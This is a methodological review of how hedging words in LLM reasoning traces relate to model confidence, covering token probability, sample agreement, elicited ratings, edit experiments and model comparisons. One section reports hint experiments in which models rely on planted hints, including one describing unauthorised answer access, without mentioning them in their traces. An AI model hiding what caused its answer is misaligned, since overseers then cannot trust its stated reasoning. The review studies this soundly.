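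The share of prose in a trace can distort tests of word scores. If word tokens have an average probability of 0.85 and all other tokens 0.95, a trace with 60% word tokens averages 0.89 and one with 90% averages 0.86. The wordier trace also has more room for hedges, so hedging and low token probability could occur together only because both are more common in traces with more prose. Comparing traces with a similar share of prose would reduce the problem.

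Token certainty also tracks how often a model solves a question better than it tracks whether an individual answer is right. The researchers had each model answer every question many times. The best of their four certainty measures scored 0.74 at ranking questions by how often the model solved them, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUROC for telling right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.615. The simplest measure, the log probability of the top token, scored 0.66 and 0.53 on the same two tests. Some of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never solved. Without them, the 0.74 fell to 0.67, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

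Pooling answers to different questions hides this weakness. When the researchers pooled all answers, the AUROC was 0.80, because 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions. A correlation between hedging and token probability across many questions may likewise reflect only that some questions are harder. A stricter test checks whether, among several traces for the same question, the more hedged ones have lower token probabilities, ideally measured only on the tokens of the final answer.

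### Agreement across samples

Agreement across samples avoids the influence of token type because it compares what the answers mean. In Yona and colleagues' method, a second model judges which answers contradict each other, and its results correlated at 0.97 with the researchers' labels on 100 examples. The judging is therefore not the main concern for short factual answers.

Estimates of confidence from repeated sampling are noisy. If a model's answers would agree with the original 75% of the time in the long run, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so two answers with estimates of 70% and 80% may have the same long-run agreement rate. The amount of disagreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, all 20 samples would be nearly identical and every answer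 would seem certain.

Sampled answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. "When did the war start?" may get several answers because there were several wars, and Yona and colleagues left out ambiguous questions for this reason. Vague answers, on the other hand, can make a model seem more confident than it is. If it says "She was born in the twentieth century" instead of giving a year, few samples will contradict it.

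For reasoning traces, the main limitation of measuring agreement between answers is that traces reaching the same answer get the same value, as the two texts about 391 did. Agreement can therefore show whether a model hedges more on questions where its answers vary, but not whether a hedge in the middle of a trace marks a moment of low confidence.

### Elicited confidence

Asking the model to rate its own confidence is simpler, but the ratings may hardly vary. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. Two of the models never gave a rating below 50.

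Cacioli adapted a screening procedure from clinical psychology that checks whether questionnaire responses are usable before anyone interprets them. The procedure splits a model's ratings at 50 and classifies them as invalid if, for example, more than 95% fall on the same side or nearly all of the model's wrong answers are rated 50 or higher. The ratings from all seven models failed this screening.

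The split at 50 makes this a crude test. A model that rated every right answer 100 and every wrong one 80 would fail, although its ratings would separate the two perfectly. The actual ratings had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, so they contained a little information. The share of ratings at the top of the scale is more informative than the verdict of "invalid", because a word score can't correlate strongly with a number that barely changes. If most ratings are near the top, a weak correlation isn't evidence that the hedges are misleading.

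The same caution applies to Cacioli's finding that token probability did not usefully predict the ratings, because ratings this uniform left little to predict. The finding also covers only small models and a single short prompt. Cacioli tried a second prompt with ten verbal categories, such as "Almost certain", but it disrupted the task, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. This may have happened because the prompt, as printed, asks only for a rating of "the answer above".

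*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides better evidence that elicited confidence differs from token probability. A linear model trained on a language model's internal activity explained about 75% of the variance in its stated confidence when it used activity just after the answer, but only about 20% when it used activity just before, where the language model selects the answer's first token. Altering the earlier activity had no effect on the stated confidence. The language model apparently assesses its answer after writing it, so token probability and elicited confidence can disagree even if both are measured well. A study that tests a word score against only one of them should name it, because "the model's confidence" could mean either.

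### The gap between wording and confidence

Yona and colleagues combined wording and internal confidence in one measure. For each claim *A* in a response, dec(*A*) is how decisive the claim sounds and conf(*A*) is the agreement across samples, both from 0 to 1. For a response with *n* claims, the measure is:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

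For example, a model might answer, "Marie Curie was a physicist. I think she was born in 1867, but I'm not sure." If the first claim has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1, its gap is 0. If the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 but 90% of the samples agree with it, its gap is 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so the response scores 0.8. Needless hedging lowers the score as much as missing hedges do.

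A model that never hedges would do well on this measure if its samples usually agreed. To correct for this, the researchers grouped answers by internal confidence and gave every group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5. They tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, the best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions. On the other set, it reached only 0.59.

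Even the 0.70 can be beaten by a model whose wording contains no information about its confidence. A model that adds "the chance that this is right is fifty-fifty" to every answer has a constant decisiveness of 0.5. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two is 0.25, so it scores 0.75, higher than any of the tested models. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging more in every answer. The researchers also compared decisiveness with confidence answer by answer for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak correlation. This correlation is stronger evidence of a mismatch than the average score, and any study that uses the measure should report both.

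Researchers can compare a word score with internal confidence by converting the score to a decisiveness rating with the help of human readers, or by calculating the rank correlation between the two. The rank correlation is simpler, and a model can't raise it by hedging everything equally.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model could use hedges consistently but differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was 90%, the word would mislead readers, but someone who knew this could interpret it correctly. Two studies tested whether models' hedges have such fixed meanings.

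Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, had models answer questions with a phrase such as "fairly certain". They defined each phrase's value as the share of answers containing it that were right, which measures accuracy rather than internal confidence. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers and was right in 20, giving the phrase a value of 65%. Liu and Cohan used a similar design but defined the value as the average agreement across samples. Both studies then compared the values on new questions from the same dataset and on other datasets.

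| | Liu, Zong and colleagues | Liu and Cohan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a phrase | Share of right answers | Agreement across samples |
| Models and datasets | 7 and 7 | 13 and 11 |
| Average error, same dataset | 8 points | 12 points |
| Average error, other datasets | 18 points | 20 points |
| Typical rank correlation between datasets | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The two studies calculated their errors differently, so only the errors within a column are comparable. In both, a phrase's value was much less accurate on other datasets. In the first study, numerical confidence from the same models had an average error of 17 points. Phrases did better than numbers within one dataset but not on others.

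The rank correlations show whether the phrases stay in the same order from one dataset to the next. The 0.77 in the second study is partly due to Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. The difference between hedged and unhedged sentences was the main thing that carried over between datasets.

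This is a reason to count hedged sentences, rather than give "probably" and "possibly" different weights, when scoring internal confidence. It doesn't apply to scores of expressed certainty, because readers interpret the two words differently.

Larger models had smaller errors, but their phrases also had more similar confidence values. The average error on other datasets was 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their phrase values was 8% of the average value. If all phrases stand for nearly the same confidence, a value from another dataset will rarely be far off, so the small errors don't show that these models use hedges precisely.

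Prompting did not solve this. Liu and Cohan tested a prompt that tells a model it has good access to its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt made hedging fit confidence better by human standards, but in their test the model's internal confidence differed even less from phrase to phrase than it did without the prompt.

Some of the instability is noise. Both studies included phrases that appeared only ten times in a dataset, and an accuracy estimate based on ten answers has a margin of error of about 30 points. However, the average rank correlation stayed at 0.21 when Liu, Zong and colleagues required at least 100 appearances. A more serious limitation is that both studies examined answers rather than reasoning traces. Liu and Cohan point out that uncertainty during problem-solving may take other forms.

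Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied reasoning traces from seven models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning, and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then used a regression to find words and phrases associated with a higher or lower probability.

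For a distilled DeepSeek model, "perhaps" and "stuck" were among the ten single words most strongly associated with low confidence, consistent with how a certainty score would count them. But "denote", "subtract" and "acre" were also among the ten, so some of the words probably reflect the type of problem. Phrases with "hmm" and "wait", such as "options hmm let", were associated with high confidence, so a word list that counts every "wait" as doubt would score them in the wrong direction.

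### What another model can read from the trace

If a trace reflects the model's confidence, a reader who sees only the trace should be able to recover that confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested this on 270 questions, mostly about facts and mathematics, using a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The model reasoned, answered and stated its confidence as a percentage. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the reader, then received the reasoning without the stated confidence.

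The reader listed the possible answers in the trace, then predicted which one DeepSeek would give, instead of estimating a percentage. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option and calculated the entropy, which is high when several answers seem likely. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the reader's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

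The two detected errors about equally well but often ranked individual answers differently. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so they shared only about a third of the variance in ranks.

One interpretation is that the trace reflects the model's confidence. As the model explores alternatives, its uncertainty appears in the text, where a reader or a word score can detect it. The other is that the stated number only summarises the visible text. In that case, DeepSeek reads its own trace much as GPT-4o-mini does and reports a lower number when it contains several competing answers, without using any separate estimate of how likely it is to be right.

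Podolak and Verma favour the second view. When the model did no reasoning, its stated confidence was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56. On factual questions, writing out alternatives in about 220 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 53%.

This doesn't rule out that the model has other information about its confidence. An AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is above chance, and a model may have information it can't express in a short reply. The evidence from internal activity also suggests that models assess an answer right after writing it.

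The experiment's design probably made the trace easier to read than usual. The researchers prompted DeepSeek to "constantly reevaluate your confidence" and to reason about it, so some traces contain remarks like "I'm pretty confident about that". They also told the reader to add the correct answer to its list of options, even if the trace didn't mention it, so the reader's own knowledge of the questions may have helped it spot errors. To make the reasoning longer, the researchers inserted "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped early, so a word list that includes "wait" would count their insertions as the model's doubt.

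A certainty score could correlate with a model's stated confidence because the model bases that confidence on the text, or because both come from an earlier internal assessment. Editing the text can help distinguish these explanations. If the stated confidence is based on the text, changing the text should change it, whereas if both come from an earlier assessment, removing a few hedges may have no effect.

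### Naming the cause and stating the degree

A reasoning trace can be faithful in two ways. It can identify what led to the answer, and its wording can match the model's own confidence in that answer. Most experiments on faithfulness test only the first.

In a study published in April 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a certain option. The researchers selected cases where the model had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that described unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

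These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

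A second classifier searched for keywords and then asked other models about unclear cases. It gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same answers, compared with 69.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. The gap was largest for hints that cited a professor, where the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. Words such as "professor" show that a trace mentions the hint, but not that the model acknowledged relying on it.

Neither experiment tests whether the traces express the right degree of confidence. Suppose a hint mentions a professor who chose C, a model switches from B to C, and with the hint present it picks C in 60% of repeated samples. Its trace could take any of four forms:

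| | Fits the 60% | Sounds too sure |
|---|---|---|
| Names the hint | "The professor chose C, so it is probably C." | "The professor chose C, so it is certainly C." |
| Hides the hint | "The dates suggest C, though I'm not sure." | "The dates clearly point to C." |

A certainty score can be used to check whether a trace's hedging matches the model's errors, but not whether the trace discloses what caused the answer. A trace can omit the cause and still hedge more where the model is more often wrong, or disclose the cause and sound far too certain. Hedges may therefore be informative even when hint experiments find low rates of acknowledgement, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones even when hedges correlate well with errors.

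Researchers also have to measure internal confidence under the same conditions that produced the trace. If the model picks C in every sample when it sees the hint, "clearly" matches its confidence, even though the answer is wrong and the reason is invented. Sampling without the hint would give a lower estimate and make the same trace look overconfident.

The hint experiments give two further reasons for caution about word scores. Anthropic found that traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so raw hedge counts could differ between the two groups because of length alone. Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is imprecise, but the gap is large enough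 to show that scoring only the final answer loses a lot of information.

### Changing the words to see what follows

The most direct way to test whether hedges influence a model is to change only the hedges. A researcher can stop a trace just before the answer, delete "perhaps" and "maybe", and let the model continue. If the answer or the elicited confidence changes, the hedges had some effect.

Such an experiment needs a control, because any edit can have an effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added one sentence to each of 240 unfinished pieces of reasoning from AI agents and measured which action the agent then preferred. Even a neutral sentence that named no action changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. With 240 cases, the margin of error is at least 3.7 percentage points, so if adding a hedge changed the preferred action in 12% of cases, its effect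 would be indistinguishable from that of a neutral sentence.

In the same experiment, one supportive sentence raised the average probability of the agent's preferred action from 0.757 to 0.989. We can't infer much about hedges from this, because support for an action adds new content and doesn't just change the tone.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, came closer to testing expressions of doubt. They studied small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They searched the models' traces for hesitation markers such as "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck". For each marker, they cut the trace just before it and again at the end of its sentence, attached the model's original answer both times, and measured the model's confidence in that answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

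Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and in 49.0% for a version trained to state better-calibrated confidence. Confidence did not systematically fall after hesitation in either model.

This is evidence against treating "wait" as a sign of falling confidence, but the attached answer is the one the model eventually gave, and the model may not have found it yet when it wrote "wait". If "wait" introduces the correction that leads to that answer, confidence in the answer should rise. A better test would separate hesitations that come before the model first reaches its final answer from those that come after.

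The researchers also tested how much the models' confidence depended on the trace as a whole. When they prevented Qwen3-VL-4B from using its trace, its average confidence fell by only 0.043. In the version with calibration training, average confidence rose by 0.012. Yet this training had raised the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76, so the model's confidence predicted its errors much better without depending more on the trace. Perhaps the model had learned which kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

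These results don't fit the idea that stated confidence summarises the visible text. But they come from small models answering questions about images, and Podolak and Verma had explicitly prompted DeepSeek to reason about its confidence. Whether stated confidence depends on the trace may therefore vary with the model and the prompt.

Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence, and in a separate test told it to use them. They report that avoiding the phrases reduced overconfidence and using them increased it, and conclude that the phrases influence confidence.

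The paper's results table doesn't clearly support this. Telling the models to use the phrases should have raised their calibration error, but the error fell in five of the seven. For Phi-4 mini, it fell from 0.285 to 0.132 while accuracy dropped from 66% to 24.5%. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so this model's average confidence after the instruction was at most about 38%. The paper describes all the models as overconfident beforehand, which puts Phi-4 mini's earlier average above 66%, so an instruction meant to raise its confidence apparently lowered it sharply.

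Telling a model which words to use can change how it approaches a problem. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 50.1% when it was told to avoid the phrases, and that gain alone would probably have lowered its calibration error. In another test, the researchers made the phrases less likely during generation instead of mentioning them in the prompt. Calibration improved in several models, and accuracy generally did not fall. This is better evidence that wording matters, but changing a phrase could still change the reasoning that follows it.

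None of these experiments adds or deletes ordinary hedges in an otherwise unchanged trace. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows how to make such edits, although it studied people's trust rather than models' confidence. The researchers replaced words like "might" with words like "definitely" and checked that the edits did not change other features, such as length. Their neutral version used "likely" and "suggests", which many word lists count as hedges, so anyone who adapts this method should first score every version with the word list.

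A cleaner test would take finished traces, remove the final answer and compare four edited versions with the original:

| Edit | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Delete the hedges | Whether the expressed doubt has an effect |
| Replace the hedges with boosters | Whether assurance has an effect |
| Add a neutral sentence | How much any edit changes |
| Introduce an error into one step | Whether the model uses the trace at all |

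For each version, the researcher would record the probability of every possible answer and then ask for a confidence rating with the original answer held fixed. If the rating changed but the probabilities did not, the rating would depend partly on the tone of the text. If only the version with an error changed either measure, the model would be responding to the content of its reasoning rather than the tone.

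Even then, the hedges could be a good sign of internal confidence. A model might write "perhaps" because it is unsure, even if the word has no further effect. To test this, a researcher has to change the model's confidence and see whether its hedging changes too. For example, the model could answer the same question with and without a document that settles it. The researcher would check that the sampled answers agreed with each other more often when the document was provided, then compare hedging between the two sets of traces, leaving out sentences that discuss the document.

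In the closest result so far, Sadi and colleagues found that models hardly hedged more in their wrong answers when the question was missing a key detail. The study didn't measure internal confidence, so the models may have been uncertain without expressing it, or they may not have been uncertain at all.

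## Comparing scores across models, tasks and rounds of discussion

Researchers often compare certainty scores, for instance between two models or between the start and end of a discussion. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer made both comparisons. They had groups of two, three or five models label 500 online comments on which human annotators had disagreed. Each model proposed a short label for a comment's theme, such as "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes". It revised the label over one to five rounds while reading one-sentence summaries of the group's earlier messages, then wrote a final version. The three group sizes and five discussion lengths gave 7,500 discussions with about 125,000 messages.

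The researchers calculated a net score per token from 65 certainty expressions and 70 hedging expressions. Every model's average score rose over the rounds of discussion. Mistral scored highest. DeepSeek scored lowest, perhaps because the researchers chose to keep its thinking text in its messages.

They state that the score only approximates how assertive the language reads and doesn't measure true certainty. They are less careful in their discussion, where they list "greater epistemic confidence" among the gains from interaction, because the rise in scores has other possible causes. The models' wording converged over the rounds, so a word like "clearly" may have spread from one model to the others through the summaries. The models' task also changed, and a model that proposes a label has more reason to write "perhaps" than one that endorses a label four others already support.

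Two control conditions would help separate these causes. In one, a single model would revise its own label for the same number of rounds without seeing other models' labels, which would show the effect of repetition. In the other, a program would strip hedges and boosters from the summaries, so the models could see that they agree but couldn't copy each other's tone.

A rising score also doesn't show that the labels improved. In one discussion, five varied labels, including "Misguided Compassion" and "Compassionate Condemnation", merged into one, "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The researchers describe this as a loss of nuance.

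### Longer texts have more room for hedges

Suppose hedges fall at random in a model's writing, on average once every 200 words. A text of *W* words then contains *W*/200 hedges on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it contains none:

$$P(\text{no hedge}) = e^{-W/200}$$

If hedges occur at random at an average rate of five per 1,000 words, the expected share of texts without a hedge is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%, for 100-word texts and *e*<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.7%, for 1,000-word texts. A study that compared this share would find a large difference between a terse model and a wordy one, even if both hedged at the same rate.

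Dividing hedge counts by text length makes the averages equal, at 0.5 hedges per 100 words, but the short texts still vary more. About 9% of the 100-word texts would have at least two hedges. A 1,000-word text would need at least 20 to match that density, which would practically never happen. A list of the most hedged texts would therefore consist almost entirely of short ones. Real hedges tend to cluster, which changes these figures, but short texts would still vary more.

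Raw counts of uncertainty markers tend to be higher in longer texts. *CEDAR-GRPO* reports that the average number of markers per trace rose from 0.87 to 1.37, but it does not adjust for length. Traces that were 57% longer would produce the same rise even if the model hedged at the same rate per word. Two other behaviours counted per trace, changing direction and ruling out alternatives, rose by 58% and 63%, so longer traces may explain part of the increase. Publishing the average number of words per trace would show whether they do.

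### Length as a rival signal

The length of a reasoning trace also predicts errors, so a word score has to be compared with it. Devic and colleagues tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on ten sets of questions. When the prompt asked for a confidence phrase, trace length had an average AUROC between 0.68 and 0.76. For a Qwen model of the same size without reasoning training, the average was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. How well length predicts errors can therefore differ between models.

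The researchers also counted six expressions in the traces: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". The AUROC of this count was between 0.68 and 0.74 for the four reasoning models, almost the same as for length. But the researchers didn't divide the count by length, so this result doesn't show that doubt is as informative as length. As printed, the search pattern for "or" has a word boundary only at the end, so it also matches "for", "factor" and "error". Since "for" is so common, the count may largely measure length.

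Another test shows that such words add little. For each set of questions, Devic and colleagues found the 50 tokens at which a model's choice of what to write was most uncertain. They counted these tokens in each trace, put the count and the trace's length on a common scale, and added them.

| Model | Length | Count of the 50 tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
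| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.702 |

Adding the count to length raised the AUROC by about 0.01, and adding length to the count raised it even less. The two measures have a median rank correlation above 0.8. The 50 tokens also include words that aren't hedges. The tokens with the most open choices in Skywork's traces include "probably" and "maybe", but also "plus", "people" and "another".

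These tests do not show whether hedge density, as opposed to a raw hedge count, helps predict correct answers once length is known. Researchers can test this by fitting one regression that predicts correct answers from length alone and another that uses length and hedge density, then comparing their AUROCs on new questions. Adding hedge density may improve the predictions, since *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found more hedges per character in wrong traces on visual puzzles even after controlling for length.

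### Hard tasks and easy tasks

A certainty score can separate hard tasks from easy ones without separating right answers from wrong ones within each task. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 30 of 100 hard ones. It writes one hedge per 100 words on every easy question and three per 100 words on every hard one, whether its answer is right or wrong.

Pooling the answers gives 120 right and 80 wrong ones, or 9,600 pairs. The right answer has fewer hedges in 6,300 pairs, the two are tied in 3,000, and the right answer has more hedges in 300. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81. But within each set, easy or hard, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, so the score only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

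Difficulty can distort comparisons between models in the same way. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that the share of hedged sentences was about twice as large on their harder benchmark, so a model tested on harder questions will probably seem more hesitant. Giving both models the same questions removes this problem, but a question may be hard for one model and easy for the other, so the weaker model may be right to hedge more. To check whether this explains a difference in hedging, researchers can have each model answer every question several times and compare hedge rates on questions that both get right about equally often.

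Devic and colleagues made a similar check for length, using 10,000 mathematics problems that a language model had sorted by difficulty. Length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance within every difficulty level. Problems within a level can still differ in difficulty, but the result suggests that length reflects more than difficulty. Devic and colleagues did not repeat this check for word counts.

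Differences in difficulty can return when a study looks only at wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues gave five models the same questions, and the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. But these percentages cover different sets of questions, because the models got different ones wrong. Comparing two models only on questions both got wrong would be fairer but would leave fewer answers.

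### Full traces and summaries

Models' scores can differ simply because the scores come from different kinds of text. Suppose DeepSeek writes 200 words of thinking with eight hedges and two boosters, then a ten-word label with neither. The whole message gets a net score of −2.9 per 100 words, while the label alone gets 0, the same as another model's bare label. Parfenova and her colleagues kept their transcripts, so they could test this explanation by removing the thinking text and recalculating the scores.

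Comparing full traces with thought summaries is just as risky. In *SELFDOUBT*, 4.3% of Qwen3 4B's full traces had no hedge, compared with 53.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries. If hedges occurred at random, these shares would correspond to averages of about 3.1 and 0.63 hedges per text. Summaries one-fifth as long as the full traces, with the same number of hedges per word, would be enough to explain the whole gap. The study also used different word lists for the two models, which could have contributed to the gap.

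Researchers can estimate the effect of summarising by having another model summarise an open-weight model's full traces, then scoring both versions. This gives only a rough guide to the effect of a company's own summaries, because the company's system may treat hedges differently.

### How training changes hedging

Models can also differ because their developers rewarded different styles. Zhou and colleagues studied models available in 2023, including three versions of GPT-3: a base model trained only to continue text, a version trained on examples of good answers, and a version also trained on human preferences. The first two used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the third did the opposite. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat models.

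The researchers then tested a reward model, a program that learns from human preferences to score answers during training. They gave it questions about capital cities, with answers that opened in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. A model trained to get high scores from this program would learn to state its answers plainly.

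The human preferences behind the reward model were less lopsided. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. People therefore seemed to prefer plain answers to emphatic ones. Some hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, so the difference doesn't prove that people rejected them because they hedged.

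This work is now historical, and it concerned answers rather than long reasoning traces. Even so, two models may be equally uncertain but hedge at different rates because they learned from different preferences. To measure the effect of a training stage, researchers need to compare versions of the same model from before and after it, using the same questions and prompts.

More recent work trains models to express doubt. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, taught a model to write a special marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The rewards depended on both the marker and the answer:

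| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | 5 | −2 |
| With the marker | 3.5 | 0 |

A further penalty applied if the model used the marker more than twice, but this calculation ignores it. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. Using the marker gives a higher expected reward when *p* is below 57%. If the penalty for an unmarked wrong answer were −5 instead of −2, that threshold would rise to 77%. A model could therefore mark far more answers because its developers chose a different penalty, without being any less sure.

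Training also changed the marker's meaning. The original model, when only prompted to use the marker, included it in 34% of its answers, and 96% of those were wrong. After training, 59% of answers contained it, and 80% of those were wrong. The trained model marked 88% of its wrong answers, up from 44%, and 72% of its unmarked answers were right, up from 39%. The marker became more useful overall and the model gave more right answers, but someone who compared only how often the marker appeared might conclude that the model had become less capable or less confident.

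### When the score becomes a target

Hedges are evidence of doubt only if a model uses them more when it is unsure. Suppose a model hedges in 60% of the answers it is unsure about and 20% of those it is sure about. A hedge is then three times as likely when the model is unsure. If a prompt to sound modest raises these rates to 95% and 90%, hedges become almost useless as evidence of doubt, because they are nearly as common when the model is sure.

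Training that rewards hedges for their own sake can have the same effect. *CEDAR-GRPO* did not directly reward uncertainty markers, because a model could earn the reward by hedging excessively without reasoning any better. The markers still became more common. Guo and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by rewarding the marker together with the correctness of the answer. Their marker can still indicate errors, but it needs testing on new questions whenever the rewards change.

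A penalty on hedges can be just as misleading. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and discourages vague wording used to avoid criticism from an automatic judge. Each caption may contain about one uncertain phrase per 90 words without penalty, and each additional one multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 180-word caption with seven such phrases has five too many and keeps about 61% of its reward. After this training, a low hedge count may mean that the model has learned to stay within the limit or has switched to vague phrases that the penalty doesn't count.

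Prompts can shift a score without any training. In Zhou and colleagues' study, explicitly asking for expressions of certainty or uncertainty raised the share of answers that contained one from 5% to 65%. Yeh and colleagues prompt a model to rewrite a finished answer with chosen hedging words, telling it to preserve the meaning and adjust only the tone. The same answer can therefore get almost any certainty score, depending on which words someone supplies. Words based on a good estimate of the model's reliability may help readers, but the information comes from that estimate, not from the model's own choice of words.

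Anyone comparing scores across models should find out whether any of the models were trained, or given a hidden instruction, to hedge more or less, though companies don't always disclose this. A useful test is to run the same questions with a neutral prompt, a prompt asking for caution and a prompt asking for directness. If the ranking of two models changes with the prompt, the original difference doesn't show that one model is generally more hesitant.

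### A design for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of models uses the same questions, prompt and kind of text, with settings matched as closely as the models allow. Each model should answer each question several times. Sadi and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, but they ran three models with a low level of reasoning and the two Gemma models with reasoning switched off, so their comparison also includes that difference.

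The analysis can then use a regression that accounts for the question and the length of the text. Let *H<sub>ijk</sub>* be the number of hedges in trace *k* by model *j* on question *i*, and *W<sub>ijk</sub>* the number of words. A suitable equation for the expected number of hedges is:

$$\log \mathrm{E}[H_{ijk}] = \log W_{ijk} + \mu + \alpha_j + \gamma\,\ell_{ijk} + u_i$$

The first term turns the count into a rate per word, and μ sets the overall level. The model effect α<sub>j</sub> is the quantity of interest. The question effect *u<sub>i</sub>* accounts for questions on which every model hedges more. The term ℓ<sub>ijk</sub> is the logarithm of the length minus its average, and γ measures whether longer traces contain more or fewer hedges per word. If α is 0.41 higher for model A than for model B, model A uses about 1.5 times as many hedges per word on the same question at the same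 length.

Hedges cluster, so negative binomial regression, which allows more variation than Poisson regression, is usually a better choice. If each model produces several traces per question, the regression also needs an effect for each combination of model and question, because traces from the same combination resemble each other.

The results of Sadi and colleagues show how much question effects can matter. Removing a key detail from a question multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.69 when they pooled all the answers, and by 4.12 in a regression with effects for questions and models. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the first averages over questions of very different difficulty and the second describes the change for a given question. The change is easier to see in the paired answers, where a model got the full question right and the shortened one wrong in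 97 cases, and did the reverse in only 20.

Controlling for length can also remove part of what a researcher wants to measure, because an uncertain model may write longer traces as it tries more alternatives. Reporting the model difference both with and without the length term is safest. If the difference disappears when length is included, researchers can report that one model writes longer traces and hedges more overall, but not that it hedges more at a given length.

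Standardising scores within each model shows how unusual a score is for that model. Suppose model A averages 4 hedges per 100 words with a standard deviation of 2, and model B averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a hard set of questions, A rises to 5 and B to 1.5. A has the larger increase in hedges per 100 words, but B has the larger increase relative to its usual variation, at 1 standard deviation compared with 0.5.

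Standardised scores can show whether unusual hedging predicts errors in both models, but not which model hedges more, because every model's average is now zero. For discussions, the average and standard deviation should come from the first round and stay fixed, since standardising each round separately would remove any rise in the average score. Scores for short texts vary more by chance, which increases the standard deviation and makes real changes look smaller.

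The whole analysis should then be repeated with at least one other word list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* is a convenient second choice because the paper prints all 19 entries and the matching rules. Unlike the list of Parfenova and her colleagues, it leaves out "must", "always" and "strongly", which could describe a comment's content instead of a model's confidence in its label. Parfenova and her colleagues print only 33 of their 135 expressions, so readers can't rebuild the original score from the paper alone.

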